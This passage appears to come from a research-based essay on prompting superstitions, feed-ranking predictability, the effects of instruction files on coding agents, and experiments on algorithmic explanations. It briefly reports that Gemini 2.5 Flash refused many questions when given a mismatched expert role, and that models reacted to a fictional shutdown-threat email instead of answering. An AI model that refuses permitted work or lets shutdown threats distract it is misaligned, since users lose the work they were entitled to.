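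Some of these errors may be reasonable. *When is a causal illusion an illusion?* discusses experiments in which frequent outcomes made people more willing to report a cause but no worse at telling real causes from false ones. People also reported more causes when they earned more points for spotting a real cause than for correctly saying there was none. A user has a similar incentive to add a phrase that might improve the answer, since they lose almost nothing if it is useless. False beliefs about control can also keep people trying, which is useful if success is still possible but otherwise wastes time. In *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, participants with a stronger illusion of control persisted longer as their rewards declined.

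The best remedy in Matute and colleagues' review is to refrain from acting about half the time and see what happens. Participants recognised useless actions accurately when they received this advice and their task was to test an action rather than to get as many good outcomes as possible. Lessons in scientific method also help, though *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* reports only partial protection.

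### A pleading phrase, worked through

Suppose a chatbot gives a good answer 60% of the time, whatever the user writes. A user sends it 100 requests. Whenever the answer is bad, she resends the request and adds that the matter is very important to her.

| Attempt | Good answers | Bad answers | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, without the phrase | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Second, with the phrase | 24 | 16 | 60% |

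The phrase has no effect, but when the user added it to 40 requests that had failed, 24 succeeded. To her, it seems to have raised the success rate from 0% to 60%. The comparison is unfair because she chose only requests that had already failed and never saw how many would have succeeded if she had retried them without the phrase.

To find out, she could retry the request in a new chat after each bad answer, tossing a coin to decide whether to include the phrase. On average, 12 of every 20 retries would succeed either way.

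In this example, she could skip the coin and get the right answer by comparing the second attempts with the first. But that comparison would mislead her if some requests were harder than others. If half of her requests succeed 90% of the time and the other half only 30%, the average is still 60%. But about 35 of the 40 failures will then be hard requests, so only about 15 of the 40 second attempts will succeed, and the useless phrase will appear to do harm.

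Small benefits are hard to detect even with a fair comparison. If the phrase really raised the success rate from 60% to 65%, the number of answers she would need for each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. She would need about 2,940 answers in total, which would take nearly five months at 20 a day. The company might change the model in the meantime. If she collected only 20 answers for each version, the better one would score lower almost a third of the time. Large effects need far fewer answers, and about 80 per version would be enough to detect a rise from 60% to 80%.

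Researchers who test prompts on actual models can collect thousands of answers automatically, but most users have only a few memorable cases. That is enough for them to notice a large improvement, but not to distinguish a small one from luck.

### Settings that do nothing

A placebo control is a setting that appears to adjust a system but changes nothing, like some pedestrian crossing buttons. *The illusion of control* (2018), by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues, tested working and random controls for a social media feed. People were more satisfied with the feed when they had a control, whether or not it worked. When the feed didn't do what they expected, they often took responsibility, even if the control was random.

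The gain in satisfaction was about one point on a seven-point scale, but a later experiment by a team that included Vaccaro found a much smaller one. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) asked 762 US adults to browse a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had an identical slider that showed a random selection, some had a button that only swapped the first two threads, and some had no setting. The largest average difference between any two groups was equivalent to 0.13 points on the seven-point scale. Follow-up experiments with regular Twitter users also found small differences.

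The difference between the two studies may come from how participants got new posts. According to Hsu and colleagues, participants in the earlier study saw only ten posts at a time, so moving even the random slider gave them something new to read. In the later study, people could scroll for more. Part of the original "placebo" effect may therefore have been a real benefit.

Only 28% of the people with the random slider used it. Hsu and colleagues estimate that using it raised the chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and people who felt more in control were also more satisfied. People who ignored their slider were no more satisfied than people without one, and shuffling the feed without offering a setting didn't help either. The researchers concluded that the small effect came from users' expectation that the slider would improve the feed. They may be right, but they did not ask about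 expectations, in case the question changed them. Participants also chose whether to use the slider, and those who did may have differed from the rest in ways the analysis did not cover.

### Which ranking rules people can learn

People who see effects where there are none might still be good at learning real rules. Popowski and colleagues tested this with 1,250 Americans and 25 rules for ranking political posts from Twitter. Each participant saw a feed ranked by one of these rules but wasn't told the rule. Posts that the rule ranked very high were at the top, and posts that it ranked very low were at the bottom. Participants then practised predicting which of two new posts the rule would rank higher, with feedback after each answer. They got no feedback in the final test, where random guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

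The researchers expected people to predict a rule accurately if it met three conditions, and to fail if it missed even one:

- **Available.** The concept behind the rule comes easily to mind. Every post displays its likes, but few people would think of counting commas.
- **Compact.** The rule forms a single idea. Likes, views and retweets can be compact together if people think of them all as "engagement", whereas likes minus toxicity plus recency doesn't add up to anything familiar.
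- **Aligned.** The person and the algorithm apply the concept in the same way. Someone who realises that a feed favours caring posts will still make mistakes if the software is bad at recognising them.

Some of the rules show how the conditions can come apart:

| Posts rank higher if they have | Available | Compact | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Better writing, as rated by a language model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
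| More first-person pronouns | No | Yes | Yes |
| A higher value of likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | Yes | No | Yes |
| More likes, after the addition of random errors | Yes | Yes | No |
| A higher score for caring plus the share of commas in the punctuation | No | No | No |

Participants were right 85% of the time when a rule met all three conditions, and 54% of the time otherwise. Their accuracy was at least 79.6% on each of the five rules that met all three, and at most 61.6% on each of the other 20. Meeting one or two conditions made no detectable difference. Some of the failures were unavoidable, however, because even someone who knows a rule can't predict its random errors.

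People were good at predicting rankings by writing quality and by severe toxicity, which both depend on large neural networks, but poor at predicting rankings by a simple count of pronouns. So a company that replaces a complicated ranking model with a short formula won't necessarily make its feed easier to understand. Popowski and colleagues think real engagement-based feeds are hard to predict because users know the general idea but not how a platform combines the signals.

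Their statistical analysis accounts for differences between participants but not between rules, a weakness similar to the error in the TikTok comparisons. This matters because the three conditions are properties of the rules, and only five rules met all three. The main result still holds, because those five were the most predictable of the 25 rules, and the chance of that would be 1 in 53,130 if the conditions made no difference. The claim that meeting one or two conditions doesn't help is less secure, since some combinations of conditions had only two rules each.

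Participants also described the rule in their own words. Those whose description matched it completely were right 97.5% of the time, so people could usually apply a correct theory once they had one. Finding one was harder. Only 133 of the 1,250 participants gave a complete or strong match, and 125 of these had seen one of the five rules that met every condition. The others mostly relied on familiar ideas. When the rule had nothing to do with engagement, 44% of participants still thought engagement mattered.

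More than 50 participants said they had added features to their theory after getting practice questions wrong. One began with the time of posting, then added replies and retweets, then wondered about political content. People with such theories rarely explained how the features combined, which made the theories hard to use and hard to disprove, since some combination would probably fit any ranking. These theories would count as mechanistic fragments in DeVito's study of how people adapt their theories.

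About 8% of participants were right at least 80% of the time even though their description of the rule matched it weakly or not at all. They succeeded because features of posts are correlated. In the posts the researchers compared, ranking by replies, retweets or views always gave the same answer as ranking by likes, and ranking by low toxicity agreed with ranking by writing quality 85% of the time. One woman put shorter posts first and scored 87%, although her feed used the formula with likes, retweets and views. Such success was unusual, and people with completely wrong theories averaged 55%.

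A theory that predicts correctly only because of a correlation will fail where the correlation doesn't hold. Someone who thinks a feed rewards politeness, when it rewards good writing, will be right about most posts but wrong about a well-written insult. A person checking whether the feed promotes abuse would need to get that case right. Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that detecting errors is a different task from predicting behaviour and often requires knowing how the system works inside.

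The experiment also gave participants help that real users lack. It told them whether their predictions were correct and showed them the lowest-ranked posts, while Facebook users get no such feedback and normally don't see those posts. The test pairs were easy too, because the two posts were far apart in the ranking. But participants had only about 20 minutes to learn, while people use the same platform for years. Real platforms also personalise their feeds and change their rules, which the experiment did not do.

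The researchers chose the 25 rules and decided which conditions each one met. They registered their plan in advance, which limits the room for hindsight, but another team might have classified some rules differently. Such differences will matter more when someone applies the theory to a real feed. If users fail to predict the feed, researchers could easily say afterwards that the concept did not come to users' minds. A fair test would have to classify the feed before measuring how well people predict it.

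## Tests of whether prompting rituals work

To test a prompting ritual, researchers take questions with known answers, put each one to a chatbot many times with and without the ritual, and count the correct answers. Most rituals tested this way do little for accuracy. Some change the answers in other ways, and at least one very odd ritual works.

### Threats and tips

Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, has said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them". In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, a report from the Wharton business school, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. One had 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which people with a PhD in the subject get about 65% right. The other had 100 engineering questions. The researchers asked each of five models from Google and OpenAI every question 25 times in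 its plain form and 25 times with each of eight additions. Some additions were threats to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy. Others were offers of a thousand-dollar or trillion-dollar tip, or pleas that the answer was very important to the user's career.

Testing eight prompt additions on five models and two sets of questions gives 80 comparisons with the plain question. Fifteen were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about four, so some of the additions probably had an effect. But 14 of the 15 came from two older Gemini models, and at least three were losses. The losses came from a made-up email warning that the model would be shut down if it failed. The Gemini models sometimes responded to the email instead of answering the question. In the one notable gain, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored almost ten points higher on the engineering questions when the prompt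 cast it as an expert who needed money for a mother's cancer treatment and could earn a billion dollars.

Meincke and colleagues concluded that threats and tips make no meaningful difference overall. But on single questions, an addition to the prompt could raise accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points or lower it by as much as 35, and they found no way to predict which questions would benefit. Some of these swings may be luck. A 36-point swing is a difference of nine correct answers out of 25. If a model gets a question right half the time, a useless addition will produce a gap at least that large about once in 65 comparisons, and the researchers made 1,584 comparisons per model on the science questions alone. Someone who tries a threat on just one question could easily see a large effect that is due to chance.

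### Rude and polite prompts

Rude prompts seemed to improve accuracy in a small experiment. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones. The very polite version might begin "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and the very rude one "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Over ten runs, average accuracy rose steadily from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 84.8% for very rude ones.

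A four-point difference on a 50-question test is two questions. The researchers found the difference highly significant, but they had counted each of the ten runs as a separate observation. This is pseudoreplication, as in the hourly TikTok snapshots. Ten runs of the same 50 questions can't show that rudeness would help with other questions.

The advantage soon disappeared even on the original questions. In a second paper, also called *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) report rerunning those questions in February 2026. GPT-4o scored 82.6% with very rude prompts and 82.2% with very polite ones, and neutral prompts had fallen to last place. OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime, or the first ranking may have been due to chance.

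The second paper also covers 570 questions from 57 subjects, four models, and two more tones, flattering and threatening. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026), the same researchers then tested the same models on 570 questions again. This time they reworded every tone, kept the wordings about equally long, and told the models to reason step by step.

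| Model | Best and worst tone, May 2026 paper | Best and worst tone, July 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Neutral (81.3%), threatening (79.3%) | Rude (89.0%), neutral (87.8%) |
| GPT-5 nano | Neutral (82.4%), threatening (71.2%) | Very rude (87.0%), polite (86.2%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Threatening (90.7%), neutral (89.4%) | Neutral (90.1%), rude (87.7%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Polite (73.0%), flattering (60.5%) | Neutral (88.3%), rude (85.3%) |

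The best tone for each of the four models changed between the May and July papers. A threat lowered GPT-5 nano's score by 11 points in the May paper, but in the July paper the threat scored within a tenth of a point of the best tone. The large gaps in May show that tone can matter for some small models. To use this, though, a user would have to know how a given wording affects a given model, and whether that model reasons before it answers.

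In the July paper, tone changed the length of the answers much more than their accuracy. Accuracy varied by three points at most, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote 44% less in response to neutral prompts than to polite ones. Companies charge for output by length, so shorter answers cost less. However, the difference in length may be due more to the instructions in the prompts than to their tone. The neutral prompt asked for "the single letter" of the correct option, and the rude one told the model not to "give any extra text".

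*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is a better test of accuracy. It used 1,446 questions and three other models, and compared tones question by question so that repeated runs did not count as extra evidence. Very rude prompts did worse than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, mostly by less than two points. When comparisons between polite and neutral prompts are included, four of 54 were statistically significant, and chance would produce about three. When the researchers pooled the subjects into sciences and humanities, no gap between tones reached two points.

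For *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), Mehta, Saxena and colleagues collected 22,500 responses from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish. Software scored the responses for eight qualities, including coherence, readability and conciseness. The researchers did not check whether the responses were correct, and a fluent mistake could score well on most of these qualities. In Spanish, all five models scored highest after a blunt challenge along the lines of "Seriously? You don't already know?" In English, the best style varied by model, with four different styles among the five models.

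The larger studies found that no tone is best for every model, and those that measured accuracy mostly found small differences. Saying "please" to a chatbot rarely lowers accuracy by more than a point or two, so people who like to say it have little reason to stop.

### Expert roles

Many users begin a prompt by giving the chatbot a role, such as "You are a world-class physics expert". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic suggest this in their guides. The Wharton group tested this practice in a later report, *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), on six models, using the same 198 science questions and 300 questions in engineering, law and chemistry.

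No expert role reliably improved the science answers, even when the expertise matched the question. On the second set, only Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when given an expert role. The engineer role, for example, raised its score by about nine points, but its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed no significant gain.

Assigning a role could also make a model perform worse. OpenAI's o4-mini answered the science questions less accurately when told to act as a layperson, a young child, or a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was assigned the role of an expert in the wrong field, it refused to answer in more than ten of every 25 attempts, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. But the same model scored almost ten points higher on the science questions in the role of a young child who sometimes mixes things up, which Basil and colleagues attributed to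 a quirk of the model.

The toddler results show that a model can act on its role by answering as if it knew less than it does, but telling it to be a physicist doesn't add to its knowledge of physics. However, in both Wharton studies, even the plain questions came with a standing instruction that began "You are a very intelligent assistant". The later study therefore measured the effect of adding an expert role to a prompt that already complimented the model, and a role might do more without the compliment.

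Roles seem to have more effect on style. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that expert roles improved format, structure and instruction-following, but could lower accuracy in tasks such as recalling facts, mathematics and coding. Someone who asks for a tax expert's answer may therefore get one that sounds more like a tax expert but is no more likely to be right. That could be worse than no effect if the professional tone makes the reader less likely to check it.

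### Sending the question twice

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested pasting the whole prompt in twice. They had reason to expect this to work, because many language models process text in order and can use only the tokens that came before the current one. If a prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th, the model processes the list before it reaches the question. With a second copy, it processes the list again after the question.

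The researchers tested repetition on seven models, with ten sets of questions each. It significantly improved accuracy in 47 of the 70 tests and never significantly reduced it. They used a lenient threshold (p below 0.1), but even so, a trick with no effect would produce only about seven significant results, and roughly half of those would be drops in accuracy. On the lists of 50 names, the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite rose from 21% to 97%.

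Further results support the explanation. Padding the prompt with full stops to the length of two copies did not help, so the extra length did not cause the gain. The gain was larger when the answer options came before the question, the order in which a second reading should matter most. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found no benefit from repeating only the question. This fits the explanation if the background text comes first, because the model still processes that text only once.

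When the models reasoned step by step, repeating the prompt improved results in only five of 28 tests and worsened them in one. Leviathan and colleagues had expected this, since a model's reasoning often begins by restating the request. Repetition is therefore likely to do little for a chatbot that reasons before it answers.

### Telling a quirk from a superstition

A good way to test whether a prompting habit works is to ask the same model a new and varied set of questions with and without it. This is a better guide than how strange the habit looks. If the habit improves the answers, it exploits a real quirk of that model. If it doesn't, anyone who keeps it up because it once seemed to help is prompting superstitiously.

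A habit can pass this test even if nobody can explain it. An explanation is still useful because it can indicate when the habit will stop working, as it did for repetition. To find out which part of a prompt causes the effect, a researcher also has to compare the prompt with one of similar length that lacks that part. Because a quirk is specific to one model, success on that model is a weak reason to recommend the habit for another.

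The cancer story is harder to assess. It helped Gemini 2.0 Flash on a set of 100 engineering questions, a better result than most rituals achieve, but there was no comparable gain on the science questions. The prompt also opens with "You are an expert at academic questions", and Gemini 2.0 Flash is the only model that benefited from expert roles in later tests. Perhaps the expert role caused the gain, and the sick mother and the billion dollars added nothing. Testing the parts separately would help to settle this, but the answer would be of little use to people who have moved on to a newer model.

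### Standing instructions for coding agents

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write, run and correct software with little supervision. Many software projects keep a file of standing instructions, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads at the start of each session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public projects with such a file. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 of these files. About three-quarters covered how to test the software and 68% described its architecture, but only 15% dealt with security.

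Unlike a threat or an offer of a tip, a file of instructions can contain information that the agent needs. But its author may be just as wrong about what it achieves, because an instruction can have three separate effects: the agent may follow it, the style of the work may change, and the work may improve. An author who sees either of the first two effects may assume the third.

Gloaguen and colleagues measured whether agents followed instruction files separately from whether they solved the tasks. They gave four agents 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from less well-known projects whose developers had written instruction files. The agents attempted each task without a file and with one that an agent had generated. They also attempted the 138 tasks with the developers' own files. A task counted as solved if the finished code passed a set of tests.

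The agents followed the instructions in the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with less than 0.01 times when the file did not mention it. They also ran more tests and read more of the project's code. But they did not solve significantly more tasks. Generated files lowered the success rate by half a percentage point on the first set of tasks and two points on the second, and raised costs by 20% and 23%. Developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points and costs by up to 19%. Descriptions of how a project was organised did not help the agents find the relevant code sooner.

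The paper's conclusion that the files "don't improve coding agent performance" is a little too strong for the developer-written files. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of about six, according to a rough calculation from the reported p-value of 0.21. Many teams would pay a fifth more for a six-point gain.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, repeated the comparison with newer agents, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Codex running GPT-5.5. They worked on 17 tasks from three projects (Claude attempted only 15 of them), with three attempts under each condition:

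| Instructions | Claude Code, attempts passed | Codex, attempts passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| The project's file, always present | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Reference pages that the agent could open when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but this is weak evidence against an effect. Khatri calculates that a study of this size would miss even a 30-point effect 43% of the time. Detecting a ten-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks. The failures are more informative. Khatri examined several attempts that failed only a few tests and judged that the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge of the project. In one, the agent found the right rule in the code but applied it incorrectly. An instruction file can supply a missing fact, but it would probably do little to prevent mistakes of that kind.

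One instruction did seem to save time. A project's file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times when the file was always present, and it took about 24% less time with instructions than without. Khatri found this pattern only after looking through the results, and on only five tasks, so it needs another test. A file that warns of a slow step can save time, while one that asks for extra checks will add to it, which might help explain why researchers disagree about how instruction files affect running time and output. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites a study by Lulla and colleagues in which the files reduced both, the opposite of what Gloaguen and colleagues found.

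*Precedent or Intent?* (2026) shows that an instruction can change the style of code without changing whether it works. The researchers asked two models to extend programs in which all the existing code followed one convention, while the project's owner wanted another. The models used the owner's convention in none of 60 attempts without guidance, 59 of 60 with a written rule, and 38 of 60 with only an example to imitate. The code passed its hidden tests in 238 of the 240 attempts, whatever guidance the model had. The written rule would therefore have served a team that wanted the convention followed but not one hoping for fewer bugs, though in this experiment there were hardly any bugs to remove.

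### Why old tips outlive the models they suited

A tip can begin as a sensible response to a real weakness. When a new model no longer has that weakness, people who still follow the tip will naturally credit it for the improvement. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a team that wrote a new rule after each type of error and saw none of those errors return in 11 working sessions. The rules may have worked, but the team did not run the agents without them, so the errors might not have returned anyway.

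Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, made that comparison for a personal collection of files that three AI agents edited every day. For each of five past failures, the study restored the files to their state just before the fix and gave the agent the original task again, three times with the fix and three times without. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent completed four of the five tasks. In three of those four, the old failure did not happen even without the fix. A written rule against overestimating how long work would take had no effect on an older model, Sonnet 4.5, either, so it may never have worked.

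Three attempts are very few. A failure that occurs in 30% of attempts has about a one-in-three chance of not appearing in any of them, so some of these fixes may still be useful. Even so, this is better evidence than a run of trouble-free sessions with every rule in place.

People are also quicker to add rules than to remove them. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a survey of 99 practitioners in which 78% had changed their rules to correct an AI's errors, most often by adding a prohibition. Another cited study, of 1,867 projects, found that instruction files more than tripled in length over their lifetime and that older instructions were less likely to be deleted. This caution is understandable, because deleting a useful rule might bring back an old problem. Many files hardly change at all. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Islam, 2026) found that 40.4% of the 3,387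 files studied had only one recorded modification.

Advice for ordinary chatbot users goes out of date in the same way. Reports from 2023 that emotional appeals or the words "take a deep breath" improved answers were about models that few people still use, but people who pass on the advice rarely name the model. In *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, from Knowledge at Wharton, Lennart Meincke recalls that when language models first came out, people assumed expert roles would really help, and adds that "it matters less today". The companies' guides still encourage expert roles, and users have little reason to doubt advice from the company that built the model.

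Some rules are worth keeping when the model changes. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays, the one failure that returned was forgetting to update a count in the documentation after adding a new item. The fix, an automatic check that rejected the work if the numbers didn't match, caught the mistake every time. That check will be useful as long as people or agents forget to update the count. But a rule that compensates for one model's weakness needs to be retested whenever the model changes.

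## Experiments on explanations and transparency

Companies could spare users much of this guesswork by explaining how their systems work, and many users would like that. For *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation*, Sonboli, Smith and colleagues (2021) interviewed 30 students at a US university about recommender systems, such as those that suggest products on Amazon or songs on Spotify. One student said, "the more transparency, the better." Another wanted to be sure that the wording of explanations would not manipulate people.

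An explanation can increase people's trust in a system, their satisfaction with it, the accuracy of their theory of how it works, or their ability to notice when it is wrong. These effects don't always occur together. Researchers usually measure trust and satisfaction with questionnaires. They can test the accuracy of people's theories by asking them to predict what the system will do, and test whether people notice errors by showing them a faulty result and recording how closely they follow it.

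Most of the experiments date from 2016 to 2021 and used systems far simpler than today's. They are still useful evidence of how people react to explanations, because those reactions have probably changed less than the systems have.

### Restoring trust after a bad grade

At one university, students on a large course noticed that some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. The instructor promised to adjust the grades statistically, which calmed the students. But when the instructor published the original and adjusted grades side by side, they were upset again. This episode inspired an experiment that Kizilcec (2016) describes in *How Much Information?*

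The participants were 103 people on an online course who had written an essay, graded it themselves and received grades from other learners. An algorithm combined these peer grades and corrected for harsh or careless graders. Each learner then saw their final grade with one of three amounts of information, chosen at random, and answered questions about the grading. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6, and counted learners as disappointed if they had graded themselves more than two points above their final grade.

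| What learners saw | Average trust, disappointed learners | Average trust, other learners |
|---|---|---|
| The grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and a description of the adjustment | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The grade, the description, the original peer grades and how the algorithm had adjusted them | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners trusted the grading about as much as everyone else when they read a description of the procedure, but not when they also saw the figures. Perhaps the figures confused them, or drew their attention back to the disappointing result. Among the other learners, the amount of information made no clear difference to their trust.

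Kizilcec calls this strong evidence, but the groups were small. The reported statistics imply that about 20 disappointed learners saw only the grade and about 15 saw the grade, the description and the figures. If about 17 saw the grade and the description, a rough calculation gives a p-value of 0.08 for the gain from adding the description and 0.03 for the loss from adding the figures. The experiment therefore gives slightly stronger support to the claim that too much detail can do harm than to the claim that a little detail helps.

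The trust score also averages together how far learners trusted their peers, how fair and accurate they found the grading, and how well they thought they understood it. It doesn't measure how well they actually understood it. The description mentioned "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which few learners could have used to predict a grade. Earlier research had found that such adjustments made peer grades about 30% more accurate, so the reassurance was probably deserved, but the same description might have reassured learners just as well if the algorithm had been faulty.

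### Explaining Facebook's feed

*Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency* (Rader, Cotter and Cho, 2018) tested different explanations of Facebook's News Feed in an online experiment and distinguished "how" explanations from "why" explanations. As Ojo summarises in *What's in a Category*, a "how" explanation describes the system's reasoning and data, while a "why" explanation gives the motives behind the system without disclosing how it works.

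All the explanations made participants more aware of how the feed works. They also helped them decide whether it was biased and whether they could control what they saw. The explanations were less helpful for judging whether the feed's choices were correct, or whether it behaved sensibly and consistently.

This makes sense, because a general description contains no information about particular posts. Someone may learn that Facebook favours close friends, but to catch a mistake they would need to know that it had left out a close friend's post. FeedVis, which showed Facebook users their hidden posts, provided that kind of information. Rader and colleagues studied people's beliefs and judgments, so a participant who became surer that the feed was biased, or that it was not, may still have been wrong.

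### "I had a solid theory before"

An explanation can also undermine a theory that seemed to work. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) built the E-meter, a program that rates the mood of a piece of writing as the user types. It has a positive or negative weight for each of 600 words and updates its rating whenever one of them appears. One version showed only a meter that moved between negative and positive. The other also coloured each word according to its weight, which revealed nearly everything the program did.

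The researchers asked 41 people to write at least 100 words about an emotional experience, using one version or the other. Afterwards, participants rated the E-meter's accuracy. They also rated the mood of their own text and reported how the meter had rated it, and the researchers used the gap between these two ratings to measure how far the program had violated expectations. Their statistical model, with rounded numbers, is:

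perceived accuracy = 6.99 − 1.74 × gap − 1.41 × colouring + 1.06 × gap × colouring

Colouring is 1 for people who saw coloured words and 0 for the rest. If the meter agreed with the user exactly, the predicted accuracy rating is 7.0 without the colours and 5.6 with them. If the two were three points apart, it is 1.8 without and 3.5 with. So the explanation lowered people's opinion of the meter when its reading of their mood was within about 1.3 points of their own, and raised it when the gap was larger.

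People whose expectations were met had little reason to doubt the program until the colours revealed its mistakes. One participant had written "I was not thrilled", and the program had counted "thrilled" as very positive. With the colours, people who disagreed with the meter could at least see that it was working systematically. Without colours, some of them guessed that it measured their typing speed.

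Someone relying on the program to judge a particular text would be worse off if the colours made them doubt a correct rating or accept a wrong one. But people who lost confidence after seeing "thrilled" had learned something true, because the program does ignore context. Its ratings were also off by about 16 points out of 100 on average on test data. A fall in trust may therefore mean that a person's theory of the program has improved. The size of these effects is very uncertain because the group that saw colours had only 18 people.

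In *Progressive Disclosure*, the same researchers had 74 participants use both versions. Beforehand, participants expected the version with colours to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, 37 preferred it and 37 preferred the plain meter. Some found the colours distracting. Both versions ran the same model, but about a quarter of those who chose the plain meter wrongly thought it considered the whole passage, which was part of the reason they were more satisfied with it.

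Both papers also draw on the same interviews with 12 students, some of whom mistook correct features of the program for errors. Several objected that it treated the word "I" as slightly negative. Other research has linked frequent use of "I" with depression and low mood, so the weight was reasonable, but it looked like a mistake to anyone who didn't know this. Others expected a text with more green words than red ones to score as positive, until they realized that one strongly negative word can outweigh several mildly positive ones.

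Springer and Whittaker propose disclosing information in stages. The E-meter would first show only the overall rating and a button asking how it was calculated. The first press would bring up a sentence of explanation, the second the few most important words, and further presses the remaining words and details of the data. One student had already tried to use the program this way, wanting to press the button again after it revealed the colours, and said "Damn it" on hearing that there was nothing more to see.

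Disclosure in stages would probably make the program more pleasant to use, though the researchers did not test the full design. The drawback for oversight is that the first stage hides the program's mistakes. An explanation on request is most useful to people who already have doubts, and users who suspect nothing, like the Facebook users who didn't know about the filter, have no reason to press the button.

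### Explanations that contain no information

If an explanation can raise trust without improving anyone's theory of the algorithm, it may not need to contain any information. Social psychologists have found that people are more likely to agree to a request that comes with a reason, even an empty one. The machine equivalent is a placebic explanation, which has the form of an explanation but carries no information about the decision, such as "We recommend this meal because our algorithm selected it for you."

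Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested such statements with a prototype that recommended food. Thirty people in three groups received real explanations, placebic ones or none. The researchers found that placebic explanations may produce levels of trust similar to those produced by real ones. This finding is tentative because, with about ten people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a very large difference, of around 1.3 standard deviations. The result is a reason to worry about empty explanations, but it doesn't establish that they produce as much trust as real ones.

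Other experiments found that bad explanations can lower people's trust in an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs from the Eurovision Song Contest had won or lost, with the help of an AI's predictions. Some participants received "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI had reached its prediction. Fewer people followed the AI with these explanations than with none, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019), Nourani, Kabir and colleagues used a program that classified images. Participants underestimated the program's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human.

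The results may differ because people could judge the songs and images themselves. Someone looking at a photograph can see that an explanation points to the wrong part of it, but few people can tell from a menu whether a meal suits their nutritional needs. If this is right, empty explanations will be most persuasive where people can't check the result, and they can rarely check a feed's ranking or a moderation filter's decision. The experiments differ in many other ways, so this is a guess.

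Nourani and colleagues' result also shows that people can trust a program too little. It may classify images accurately for reasons that look absurd to them. Someone who judges it by its explanations will then underrate it, just as the students underrated the E-meter because of the word "I".

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the 2002 experiment by Rozenblit and Keil that established it. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, and rated their understanding again after writing, after answering a test question and after reading an expert's explanation. In several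 versions of the experiment, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. They overestimated their understanding of devices more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

One likely reason, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing what happens inside it. People can easily make this mistake with a chatbot, since they can use it well without knowing what a token is. Easy access to answers may make the illusion worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people feel they know whatever they could quickly get from a search engine or an AI, and that they may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they trust the source.

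*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations from an AI system create the same illusion. Participants acted as private lenders and saw 16 loan requests, each with the predicted risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The predictions came from 100 decision trees, which together are too complicated for a person to follow. Coloured shading showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the prediction. The researchers observed 40 people as they worked, then repeated the study online with 107 more. In both studies, participants felt they understood the system less well after the researchers tested them on it.

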